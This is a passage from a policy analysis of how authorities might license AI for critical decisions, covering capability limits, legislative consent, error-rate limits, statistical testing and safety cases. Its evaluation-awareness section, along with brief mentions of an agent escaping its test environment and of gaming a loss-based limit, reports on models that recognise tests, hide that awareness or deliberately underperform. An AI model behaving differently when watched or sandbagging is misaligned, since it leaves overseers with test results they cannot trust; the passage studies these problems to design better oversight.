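A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four words. Lower is better. One advantage of the measure is that pretraining loss has tracked progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who considered the measure a much better guide than computing power alone, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

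On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it is measured after pretraining, so it misses any gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Four OpenAI models illustrate the problem, using scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

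| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, explains that a company could also game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to recent incidents.

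Perplexity still has some use despite Kaplan's strong objections. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading laboratories' models, which Ivanov regards as uncertain, a cap might roughly halve the speed of progress, but it would not limit what AI can eventually do.

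Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, with auditors inside laboratories to check the figures. This version would be much harder to game. But neither version covers whether a hospital may use a model, and a model well under any capability limit can still write dangerous prescriptions.

### Consent from the legislature

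A government seeking permission to use AI would often be asking its own officials. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the US executive get approval from Congress before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. O'Keefe bases the idea on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials.

In the version that the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) published, a statute would first ban AI from a list of protected uses. The president could then send Congress a detailed proposal for one system, covering its design, safeguards, users, permitted and forbidden uses, oversight and allowed modifications. After negotiations, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill to permit that system, and the ban would still apply to all others.

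Requiring approval from Congress gives voters a say in decisions that no technical test can settle, such as how the state may watch its citizens. Because the system stays out of use if Congress does nothing, the executive also has a reason to disclose information that it might otherwise withhold.

The drawbacks of requiring approval from Congress are delay and limited expertise. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a minority could block a useful system for unrelated reasons. A new model may replace the proposed one before the vote, which makes the list of allowed modifications very important. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could examine proposals if it had more technical staff.

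The legislature's consent would be a weaker check in a parliamentary system such as Britain's, where the government usually controls the majority. Requiring a supermajority or an independent technical opinion might work better there. In any country, the procedure is suited to a few systems a year and couldn't handle the volume if every benefits office had to use it.

### Requiring no permission

There is a serious case for having no approval body and relying on liability instead, mainly because delay causes harm. If a system makes fewer errors than the people it would replace, some patients it would have saved die during the review. Officials still have strong reasons to ask for one more study, because the public can identify the victims of a bad system they approved but not the patients who died waiting for a good one.

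Requiring permission also protects established companies, which can survive a year without sales, while a small firm with a better product may run out of money. The heads of leading laboratories have proposed some of the institutions that would control entry to their own market. With fewer suppliers, more hospitals and banks would depend on the same model and share its mistakes.

Officials may not know enough for their review to justify the delay. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists, who support a new body, concede that expertise is concentrated in private companies and that there is no settled way to assess advanced models scientifically. An approval based on poor tests could be worse than none if it led hospitals to stop doing their own checks. Companies know their own systems best, and the risk of paying damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

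Rival countries would not wait, and those that allowed AI decisions sooner would get the benefits first and learn from experience. Companies might move there. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its test environment. A permanent permission requirement could put every domestic company at a similar disadvantage while foreign ones carried on.

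These arguments are strong enough to rule out prior permission for most uses of AI. For critical decisions, the strength of the argument from delay depends on numbers such as error rates and review times. Suppose people make a million decisions a year, with a harmful error in 2% of them. A good AI system would make harmful errors in 1% of those decisions, and a bad system in 5%. Review takes six months and catches every bad system. Without review, a bad system runs for a year before anyone notices and withdraws it.

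Reviewing a good system causes 5,000 extra errors, because people keep making the decisions for another six months. Letting in a bad one causes 30,000. If p is the probability that a system is bad, review prevents more errors than it causes when 30,000p is greater than 5,000(1 − p), or when p is above about 14%. If review takes only two months, the threshold falls to about 5%. If a six-month review catches only half of the bad systems, it rises to 25%.

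Nobody knows p for AGI-level systems, and it will differ between dosing and lending. But the calculation suggests that whether to require permission depends partly on how good the authority is. Requiring permission can be worthwhile even if most applicants are good, provided the authority is quick and competent, but it may lead to deaths if the authority is slow and ignorant.

Liability moves the hard questions to judges and juries, who usually know less about AI than a specialist regulator would. It also favors richer companies, because a hospital that worries about lawsuits will prefer a supplier that can pay a large judgment. A legislature can do more for small firms by basing fees on revenue and giving every applicant the same test data.

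Foreign competition is a much better argument against licensing the training of models than against requiring approval for their use. A laboratory can train a model in another country, but a hospital in Ohio can't move its patients there. The same approval rule would apply to any model that sets those patients' doses, whether it is Chinese, French or American.

### Recognising approvals from other countries

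Testing every model again in every country would waste time, including that of scarce experts. Medicine has a partial solution. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has offered a faster route to approval for drugs that certain foreign regulators have approved, including those of the United States, the European Union and Japan, though it can still refuse them.

Mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's approvals, demands more trust. The United States and the EU have such an agreement for aircraft, but it came under strain after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the crashes, European officials carried out their own review and let the aircraft return to service two months after the FAA did. Countries would be at least as wary of an AI approval from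 a body that the applicants fund.

For AI, an agreement would have to cover several matters that aircraft treaties can mostly take for granted:

- **The same system.** Both countries must mean the same model version, instructions, filters and connected tools. An approval for a product name is not enough.
- **The same question.** If one country compares a system with the average doctor and another with a good one, a pass in the first may be a failure in the second.
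- **Local evidence.** American hospitals usually measure blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and British ones in millimoles per litre, so a reading of 180 in one country is 10 in the other. An insulin tool that works in Boston still needs tests in Birmingham.
- **Shared bad news.** Each regulator must quickly tell the other about accidents, suspensions and new faults, and have access to the evidence behind an approval.

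The last condition will be difficult to meet. A test might reveal that a model can break into power stations, and the government that learns of it may classify the result. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists also expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Countries could more realistically start by recognising each other's test results and making their own decisions. That would avoid most of the repeated work without asking any government to give up control over its hospitals.

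### One model in a hospital, a bank and a grid control room

Suppose an American laboratory sells access to a general model. A software company uses it to build a hospital tool that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. A bank wants to use the same model to decide small-business loan applications, and a grid operator wants to use it to reroute power.

With liability alone, all three could start immediately. A licensing authority or Hassabis's standards body would examine the model once, mostly for dangers such as cyberattacks, and might approve it without checking any of its decisions about doses or loans. Congress would be involved only if one of the users were a government agency with a protected use. None of these arrangements requires anyone to check whether the model is good enough at the particular job.

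Sector regulators should decide, using common evidence from the technical office. The laboratory would submit a fixed version of its system to the office, which would test how consistently it answers, how easily hostile text misleads it and whether it reads documents correctly. Assessors would need guaranteed access to the system for these tests. The office would send the same file to all three regulators.

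The FDA would then decide on the warfarin tool, using its existing power over medical devices. The bank's federal supervisor would decide on lending, but Congress would first have to give it the power to approve such systems in advance, because supervisors now mostly examine what banks are already doing. For the grid, NERC could write a standard that requires approval, and the federal commission that oversees NERC could approve the standard. Congress should specify in the statute whether these two bodies may refuse an individual operator's software, since they now mainly set and enforce general standards. The regulators might well reach different decisions. For example, the FDA could permit dosing within a narrow range while the bank supervisor refused to let a system reject loans.

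The shared office is most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a bank examiner finds that the model reads the decimal comma in foreign documents as a thousands separator, and so greatly overestimates some applicants' income. The same fault could turn a foreign laboratory's blood-clotting result of "2,5" into 25, and the warfarin tool would withhold a drug that the patient needs. A bank supervisor has no reason to think about warfarin, but the office would warn the FDA the same day. The statute could also let the office order a short suspension of the model in every sector until each regulator had checked the uses it oversees.

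Suspending the system immediately could be dangerous on the grid, where operators may have come to depend on it. The grid regulator should therefore refuse permission unless the operator can switch to another method within minutes. The office should also keep a register of which essential services use which model, because three regulators could each make a sound decision and still leave a city's hospital, bank and power supply dependent on one company's servers.

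## Setting an acceptable error rate and testing against it

Before the FDA could refuse the warfarin tool as unsafe, it would have to decide how many wrong doses are too many. Neither people nor machines get every critical decision right, so an authority needs an acceptable failure rate, the highest frequency of harmful error it will permit for a stated use. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and China's rules all depend on some idea of acceptable risk, but none puts a number on it.

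An acceptable error rate has to take into account how many decisions a system makes. Under a limit of one failure per million decisions, a system that makes 100 million decisions a year could fail 100 times a year and still comply. The authority also has to separate errors by severity. If a tenfold overdose and a slightly low dose count equally, a provider can meet the limit by fixing only the minor errors.

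Tests also need a rule for scoring refusals to answer. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures when they tested models on easy questions, which cut the consistency score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 67.4% to 63.0%. That rule would be too harsh for a dosing tool that passes difficult cases to a pharmacist, but when a system running a power grid has only seconds to act, a refusal could be as bad as a wrong answer.

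### Ways to set the limit

The best-known fixed limit comes from civil aviation, where a failure that could destroy an aircraft must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Aviation authorities derived this limit from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. The authorities required new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident caused by system faults per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them.

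A fixed limit is public and treats every applicant alike. But regulators don't have decades of accident records for AI decisions, so the first limits would be partly guesswork. A limit far stricter than clinicians' error rate would keep out tools that make fewer mistakes than clinicians do.

Requiring the system to match a competent professional avoids that mistake because it compares the system with the people it would replace. Britain's law on self-driving vehicles takes this approach, and Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals uses rates of agreement with doctors. The legislature has to choose carefully how skilled that professional should be, since a system that only matches the median doctor is worse than half of all doctors. If patients would otherwise spend months on a waiting list, the right comparison may be with no care at all.

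Human error rates are often unknown, and measuring them takes a lot of work. If people are wrong in 2% of cases and the system in 1%, a study needs about 2,300 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same experts should grade both sets of answers without knowing which came from the system.

A system and a person with the same error rate can also make different kinds of errors. Kelly and colleagues gave people some of the same easy questions as the models. People got 90.8% right, fewer than the best models, but they were most accurate at interpreting pictures, where the models were weakest. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Hospitals have built their checks around human mistakes, such as confusing two drugs with similar names, so a system with the same error rate as a doctor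 could do more harm if those checks aren't designed to catch its errors.

British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", so they must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a pharmacist's check on unusually high doses would cost a hospital $200,000 a year and prevent ten serious overdoses. At $20,000 per overdose, the hospital would have to pay for the check even if the dosing tool already met a numerical limit.

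This duty keeps up the pressure to improve, which a fixed limit doesn't. Its weakness is that providers know much more than regulators about what an improvement would cost. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that the duty also works better with measurements. Ashmore thinks engineers can measure software reliability in some cases but not all, so technical standards are unlikely to require measurement. A company that only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk.

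For most critical decisions, an authority should probably combine all of these methods. It could measure how often good professionals make harmful errors, set a fixed limit at or somewhat below that rate, and require any further precaution whose burden is small compared with the harm it prevents. The applicant would then have a definite target that is realistic because it is based on human performance.

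### Levy and Perl's two-stage proposal

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose setting the limit and testing against it in separate stages. In the first stage, an authority publicly fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of inputs, ε, within which the system must stay reliable. For a car's camera, the range might cover glare, dirt and sensor noise. Engineers can't derive δ or ε from the system itself. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some deaths in return for mobility.

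In the second stage, a statistical test estimates the failure rate and puts an upper bound on it. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ. The test uses two existing tools, RoMA for single inputs and gRoMA for a whole category:

1. The tester draws a random set of inputs from one category, such as images containing a pedestrian, and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
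2. For each image, RoMA creates many slightly altered copies within the range ε and runs them through the network.
3. For each copy, RoMA records the network's confidence in its most favoured wrong answer.
4. RoMA checks whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do.
5. It uses the curve to calculate how likely an altered copy is to push the wrong answer past a set threshold.
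6. gRoMA averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

The curve lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample. The estimate therefore depends on the curve having the right shape far from the middle, where there are few or no observations.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic emergency braking system. They set δ at aviation's one in a billion per hour and divide it among sources of failure:

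total risk ≈ Σ (share of time in condition i × failure probability in condition i) ≤ δ

The conditions are glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. If glare occurred 2% of the time and its share of the budget was 0.4 in a billion, the failure probability during glare could be up to 20 in a billion. This is a good way to turn a vague safety goal into targets engineers can work on. But the braking example is only an illustration. Levy and Perl did not measure the failure rate of a real braking system, which they say a full validation would have to do.

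Testing for a failure rate of one in a billion would be impossible using Hoeffding's inequality. Even if the estimated failure rate were zero, 99% confidence would require ln(100)/(2δ²) samples, where δ is the highest acceptable failure rate. With δ at one in a billion, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. With δ at 1%, it is about 23,000 images, which is feasible.

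A more basic gap in gRoMA is that it leaves out images the network already misclassifies. It starts from correctly classified images and measures how easily those answers become wrong. A network that missed one pedestrian in ten in perfect weather could still get an excellent result on the other nine. An authority would therefore need a separate limit for ordinary errors.

Language models are harder to assess because their confidence scores often fail the check for a normal distribution, even after the transformation, when testers swap random characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors. The estimates can still be accurate. In one comparison, RoMA estimated a model's robustness at 94.44%, and the exact figure was 94.61%. But the formal guarantee no longer holds, so Levy and Perl accept that the result can't support a certificate.

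They suggest redefining the range of inputs, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of altering characters, since the scores then usually fit the curve. The mathematics then applies again, but the certificate could be less useful because it would no longer cover typing errors, which tired nurses do make. The method also needs a list of possible answers with a confidence score for each. A general model that writes a treatment plan has no such list, and two plans can differ in wording while recommending the same drug.

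The two-stage structure is still worth adopting without RoMA. An authority could publicly set the limit and the range of inputs, then have experts grade the system's answers to a random sample of real cases. This requires much simpler statistics than RoMA does.

### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, find the value at which a clean record of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

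(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system completes 250 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. The true rate might be far lower, but the trials can't rule out that the system harms one patient in a hundred.

| Limit to demonstrate | Trials needed, with no failures | Expert time at two minutes per case |
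|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 250 | About 8 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| One in a million | 3 million | 100,000 hours, or nearly 60 working years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion hours of operation | Not applicable |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so after a single failure in 250 trials, the authority can conclude only that the rate is below 1.9%. A test that allows no failures can also reject systems that meet the limit. With a limit of 1%, such a test needs 300 trials, and a system with a true rate of 0.5% would fail 78% of the time. A larger test that permits some failures is fairer. In 3,000 trials, the authority could allow up to 20 failures and still be 95% confident that the rate is under 1%, and the same system would pass about 92% of the time.

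Passing the test is weaker evidence that a system meets the limit if the company can retake it. If a company submits 20 different versions whose error rates are all exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The authority should require companies to register every attempt beforehand and should use new cases for each one.

### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

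Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so even a test running 1,000 copies at once would take 342 years. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

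Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find. Retraining a neural network to fix one error may also create others, so strictly the count of trials without a failure should start again from zero after each retraining.

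Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore support a prediction about the next thousand hours, but not about the next billion. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

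Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Engineers may be able to measure the reliability of a system that receives few inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take about 16 months instead of over a million years. This matters for AI because many critical decisions are infrequent but quick to test. For example, a clinic sets a patient's warfarin dose every few weeks, while a computer could run thousands of test cases an hour.

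The bottleneck is then checking whether the answers are right, which Butler and Finelli also mention. An expert can grade 3,000 doses in a few weeks, but grading three million would take more than a career. Experts also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one answer in a thousand, their errors will far outnumber the failures of a system that fails one time in a million. Testing can realistically support limits from about one in a hundred down to perhaps one in ten thousand.

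The authority needs other evidence for stricter limits, which a provider might set out in a safety case. The authority can also reduce how much depends on the model. Suppose a model that runs a power grid issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 decisions, and separate protective equipment fails to block one such command in 10,000. A dangerous command then gets through once in ten million decisions, if the two failures are independent. Engineers can measure both rates but have much more trouble proving that the failures are independent.

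### Why the same average can carry more risk

Suppose 1,000 doctors each set 100 warfarin doses a year and make a harmful error in 1% of them. If their errors are independent, patients suffer about 1,000 errors a year, and the total almost always falls between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose one model sets all 100,000 doses with the same average error rate. The expected total is still 1,000, but the spread can be far wider:

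variance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of decisions, p is the error rate, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two decisions. The standard deviation is 31 errors if there is no correlation and about 995 if the correlation is just 0.01. A system could therefore have one disastrous year among mostly very good ones, for example after an update that makes the system misread a common laboratory format.

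Hospitals can usually treat a few cases of serious bleeding a day. They might not have enough blood or intensive care beds if hundreds of patients received the wrong dose in the same week, so some people would die who would have survived the same error in an ordinary week. The errors may also all affect one group, such as everyone with a particular kidney disease.

Second opinions also lose value when both doctors consult the same model. If two doctors are each wrong 1% of the time and err independently, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. If they share a model, both could be wrong in one case in 100. Models from different companies also share some errors. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions in groups of four close variants. In one group, 15 of 18 models from three companies failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants together produced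 only 11 wrong answers. Butler and Finelli had found the same weakness in conventional software, where engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently.

Real doctors' errors must also be somewhat correlated, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. With a shared model, one repair can correct a fault in every hospital at once, whereas changing the habits of 1,000 doctors takes years. The extra risk from a shared model is greatest when nobody notices the fault quickly.

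An authority should therefore limit the harm from a single shared failure as well as the average error rate. Suppose it decides that no single fault may harm more than 50 patients. If a plausible fault would harm one patient in 200, and the hospital would take five days to notice, the system can handle at most 2,000 patients a day (2,000 × 5 ÷ 200 = 50). It could handle more if the hospital detected faults faster. The limit has to apply to all users of the model together, since the same fault could harm 50 patients at each of 20 hospitals, or 1,000 in total.

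### When the test cases differ from real ones

The rule of three applies only if the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. Suppose the warfarin tool makes harmful errors for 0.5% of patients under 80 and 4% of older ones. If a tenth of the test patients are over 80, the average error rate is 0.85%, and the tool passes a 1% limit. In a group of care homes where 60% of residents are over 80, the same tool would have an error rate of 2.6%.

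Inputs also change over time. Laboratories introduce new report formats, and loan applicants learn which phrases help them. Levy and Perl concede that a material shift in inputs immediately invalidates the certified failure rate. The authority can reduce this risk by defining the permitted inputs in terms software can check, such as age range, language and type of laboratory report, and by requiring the system to pass everything else to a person. It can also set the limit separately for each important group. This makes testing more expensive, since ten groups with a 1% limit would need about 300 trials each, but without separate limits, a tool that is dangerous for a smaller group could pass because it works well for the majority.

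Large test sets often contain less information than they appear to. A company might take 300 patient records, reword each one in ten ways and report 3,000 trials. If the rewordings of a record always succeed or fail together, the company has only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1% rather than 0.1%. For the best 12 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the correlation between variants of a question was only 0.09 to 0.20, which would make the 3,000 trials worth roughly 1,100 to 1,700 independent ones.

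A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some attempts. On single tries, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap grew to 29.4 points when the models had to answer all four variants of a question correctly on each of four attempts, and even GPT-6.2 Astra did so for only 92.4% of the groups of variants.

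Inconsistency matters when the system handles the same person repeatedly. If a tool reviews a patient's dose every week, and each review has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in a year is 41%. Inconsistency doesn't bias the average error rate in a test that tries each of many random cases once, because some of the unstable answers will be wrong in the test too. But the authority should also run some cases many times, and set a limit per patient as well as per decision.

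The test must also use the same settings as the hospital. Many models have a setting that controls how much computation they use to reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score was 67.6% at its highest setting and 35.3% at a low one. Unless the approval specifies the setting, a provider could get a model approved at a high setting and then sell it at a low one, which costs less to run.

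### When models recognise a test

Running more trials won't give an accurate error rate if a system behaves differently when it is tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its test behaviour unrepresentative, and it has become common. On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its tests of unreleased models, part of wider research on how well people can oversee AI agents. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than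 they expected.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether 12 models could correctly recognise a test, not just consider the possibility of one. They showed the models transcripts of tests and of real use, and scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

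The effect on a safety test could be large. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time in real use, exactly at the limit, but recognises 80% of test cases as tests and makes no errors on those. It would fail 0.2% of the time in the test, and its chance of passing 300 trials without a failure would rise from 5% to about 55%. Li and colleagues explain that the bias can also go the other way, because a model may behave badly in a simulation when it can tell that its actions have no consequences. It may also deliberately do poorly on a test of its abilities.

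How often awareness changes behaviour is much less certain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models stated that they were being tested. But Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos 5.2 connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic didn't report how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, a regulator can't correct the test results.

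Regulators also can't rely on models to disclose when they recognize an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations in AISI's testing but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The developer of the Beam model compares how often it mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. If it does so much more often in the evaluations, they are probably unrealistic. This check is useful and takes little effort, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

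Evaluation awareness probably matters less in tests of routine accuracy than in tests for misconduct. A request for a warfarin dose can look the same in a test as in a clinic, and most wrong doses would come from misreading a record, not from a deliberate choice. Awareness is a much bigger problem when testing whether an agent would copy patient files or switch off a safety alarm, because a realistic opportunity to misbehave is hard to stage. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

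The best remedy for a dosing tool is to run it on live cases while clinicians make the actual decisions without acting on its answers, and have experts compare the two later. The model then gets the same inputs as it would in use, with no artificial signs of a test. This won't work for dangers that seldom arise naturally, but assessors can use access to a model's internal workings to test for those. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. It is less clear whether this works on a leading model that nobody deliberately trained that way, and an authority may sometimes have to conclude that it has no valid measurement. At least one outside evaluator has already declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

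## Requiring a safety case, technical standards and independent assessment

Testing can't measure very rare failures, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in use. To cover what tests miss, an authority can require a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines how to apply them to the most advanced AI. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so the authority can refuse permission if the argument has a gap, without showing that the system is dangerous.

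### The parts of a safety case

The applicant begins with a top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) offers a general one, which is that the system will do what it is meant to do, within its defined scope and throughout its life, without introducing unacceptable risks. An applicant would have to replace "unacceptable" with the authority's error limit and describe the setting precisely, including the system's version, users, permitted inputs and surrounding equipment.

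Nobody can prove such a broad claim directly, so the applicant divides it into sub-claims and supports each with evidence, such as test results, design documents, records of past use and emergency drills. The applicant then lists reasons why a sub-claim might be false even though the evidence is accurate. It can address these doubts by providing more evidence, changing the system or narrowing the setting in which it is used. The applicant must disclose any doubts that remain, and the authority decides whether to accept the risk.

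The step from sub-claims to the claim they support is easy to get wrong. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that this step should be deductive, so that if all the sub-claims are true, the claim must be true as well. This is demanding because the applicant has to show that the sub-claims cover everything that matters.

### A safety case for ambulance dispatch

Suppose an ambulance service for 1.5 million people wants an AI system to answer emergency calls, set their priority and send vehicles without waiting for a person. The top claim in its safety case is that, for English-speaking callers in this region, version 4 of the system is at least as safe as the current dispatchers and misses no more than 15% of cardiac arrests. The dispatchers in this example miss 22%, because cardiac arrest is hard to recognise by telephone. A dying person may gasp in a way that callers describe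 as breathing or snoring.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises enough cardiac arrests | Over six months it processed live calls without acting on them, and missed 44 of 400 arrests (11%, with a 95% upper bound of about 14%) | Few of the 400 callers struggled with English | A dispatcher takes over any call where the caller does |
| It sends a vehicle that can arrive quickly | Engineers replayed 10,000 past dispatches | It may have the wrong position for a vehicle | A separate, conventional program rejects any position more than a minute old |
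| It copes with a surge in calls | Engineers simulated a storm with five times the usual calls | Worried callers may ring again and again | Engineers add repeat calls and run the simulation again |
| The service can carry on without it | In unannounced monthly drills, staff took over within 90 seconds | Dispatchers may lose their skills | Each dispatcher works one shift a week without the system |

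This safety case still doesn't cover the advice the system gives callers while the ambulance is on its way. The system could wrongly tell somebody to stop chest compressions, so patients could die even if all four sub-claims were true. The applicant must either add a fifth sub-claim about this advice or leave the advice to staff.

Now suppose the supplier offers only two benchmark results, 97% on a written examination for dispatchers and 94% on 2,000 written descriptions of emergencies. These results support only the first sub-claim, and not very strongly, because a written description gives the facts in order, while a real caller may shout, cry, give the wrong address or hang up. The supplier has no evidence that the system can find an ambulance, keep working during a storm or hand over to staff.

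Those omissions can be disastrous. In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service switched to computerised dispatch with software that needed nearly perfect information about the position of every ambulance. The software didn't get that information, so it sent the wrong vehicles or several to the same patient. Callers who were still waiting rang again, which slowed the service further, and the next day staff went back to doing much of the work by hand. A test of how well the software understood emergencies would not have revealed the problem.

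A system that does well on past cases may also fail to improve care. Blomberg and colleagues (2019) tested software on recordings of emergency calls in Copenhagen, where it recognised 84% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers had recognised 73%. They then ran a randomised trial, published in 2021, in which the software alerted some dispatchers during live calls. Among the arrests the software flagged, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The software only advised dispatchers, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a system that acts by itself, but a supplier would still need to show that benefit in a live trial.

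### How much confidence a safety case deserves

A long safety case can look thorough and still deserve little confidence, because small doubts about its sub-claims add up. If an applicant is 95% sure of each of four sub-claims, and the top claim depends on all of them, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. With 20 independent sub-claims at 95%, the chance that all are true is 36%.

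Those doubts are hard to quantify. Barrett and colleagues found this in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025) when they applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to an argument that a model was not capable enough to give attackers dangerous help with cyberattacks, although the attempt did show them ways to improve the argument. An authority could reasonably ask for numbers based on measurements, such as counts of missed cardiac arrests. Elsewhere it could ask for a written explanation of the doubt, since admitting that nobody knows the figure is better than inventing one.

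Bloomfield and Rushby support safety cases but have serious objections to how AI developers approach safety. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they worry that developers define the system too narrowly, explain too little about which risks are tolerable and have no theory for predicting a model's behaviour. They also point out that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday software does, and that everyday methods don't scale to that level. The benchmark-only case for ambulance dispatch has all of these faults.

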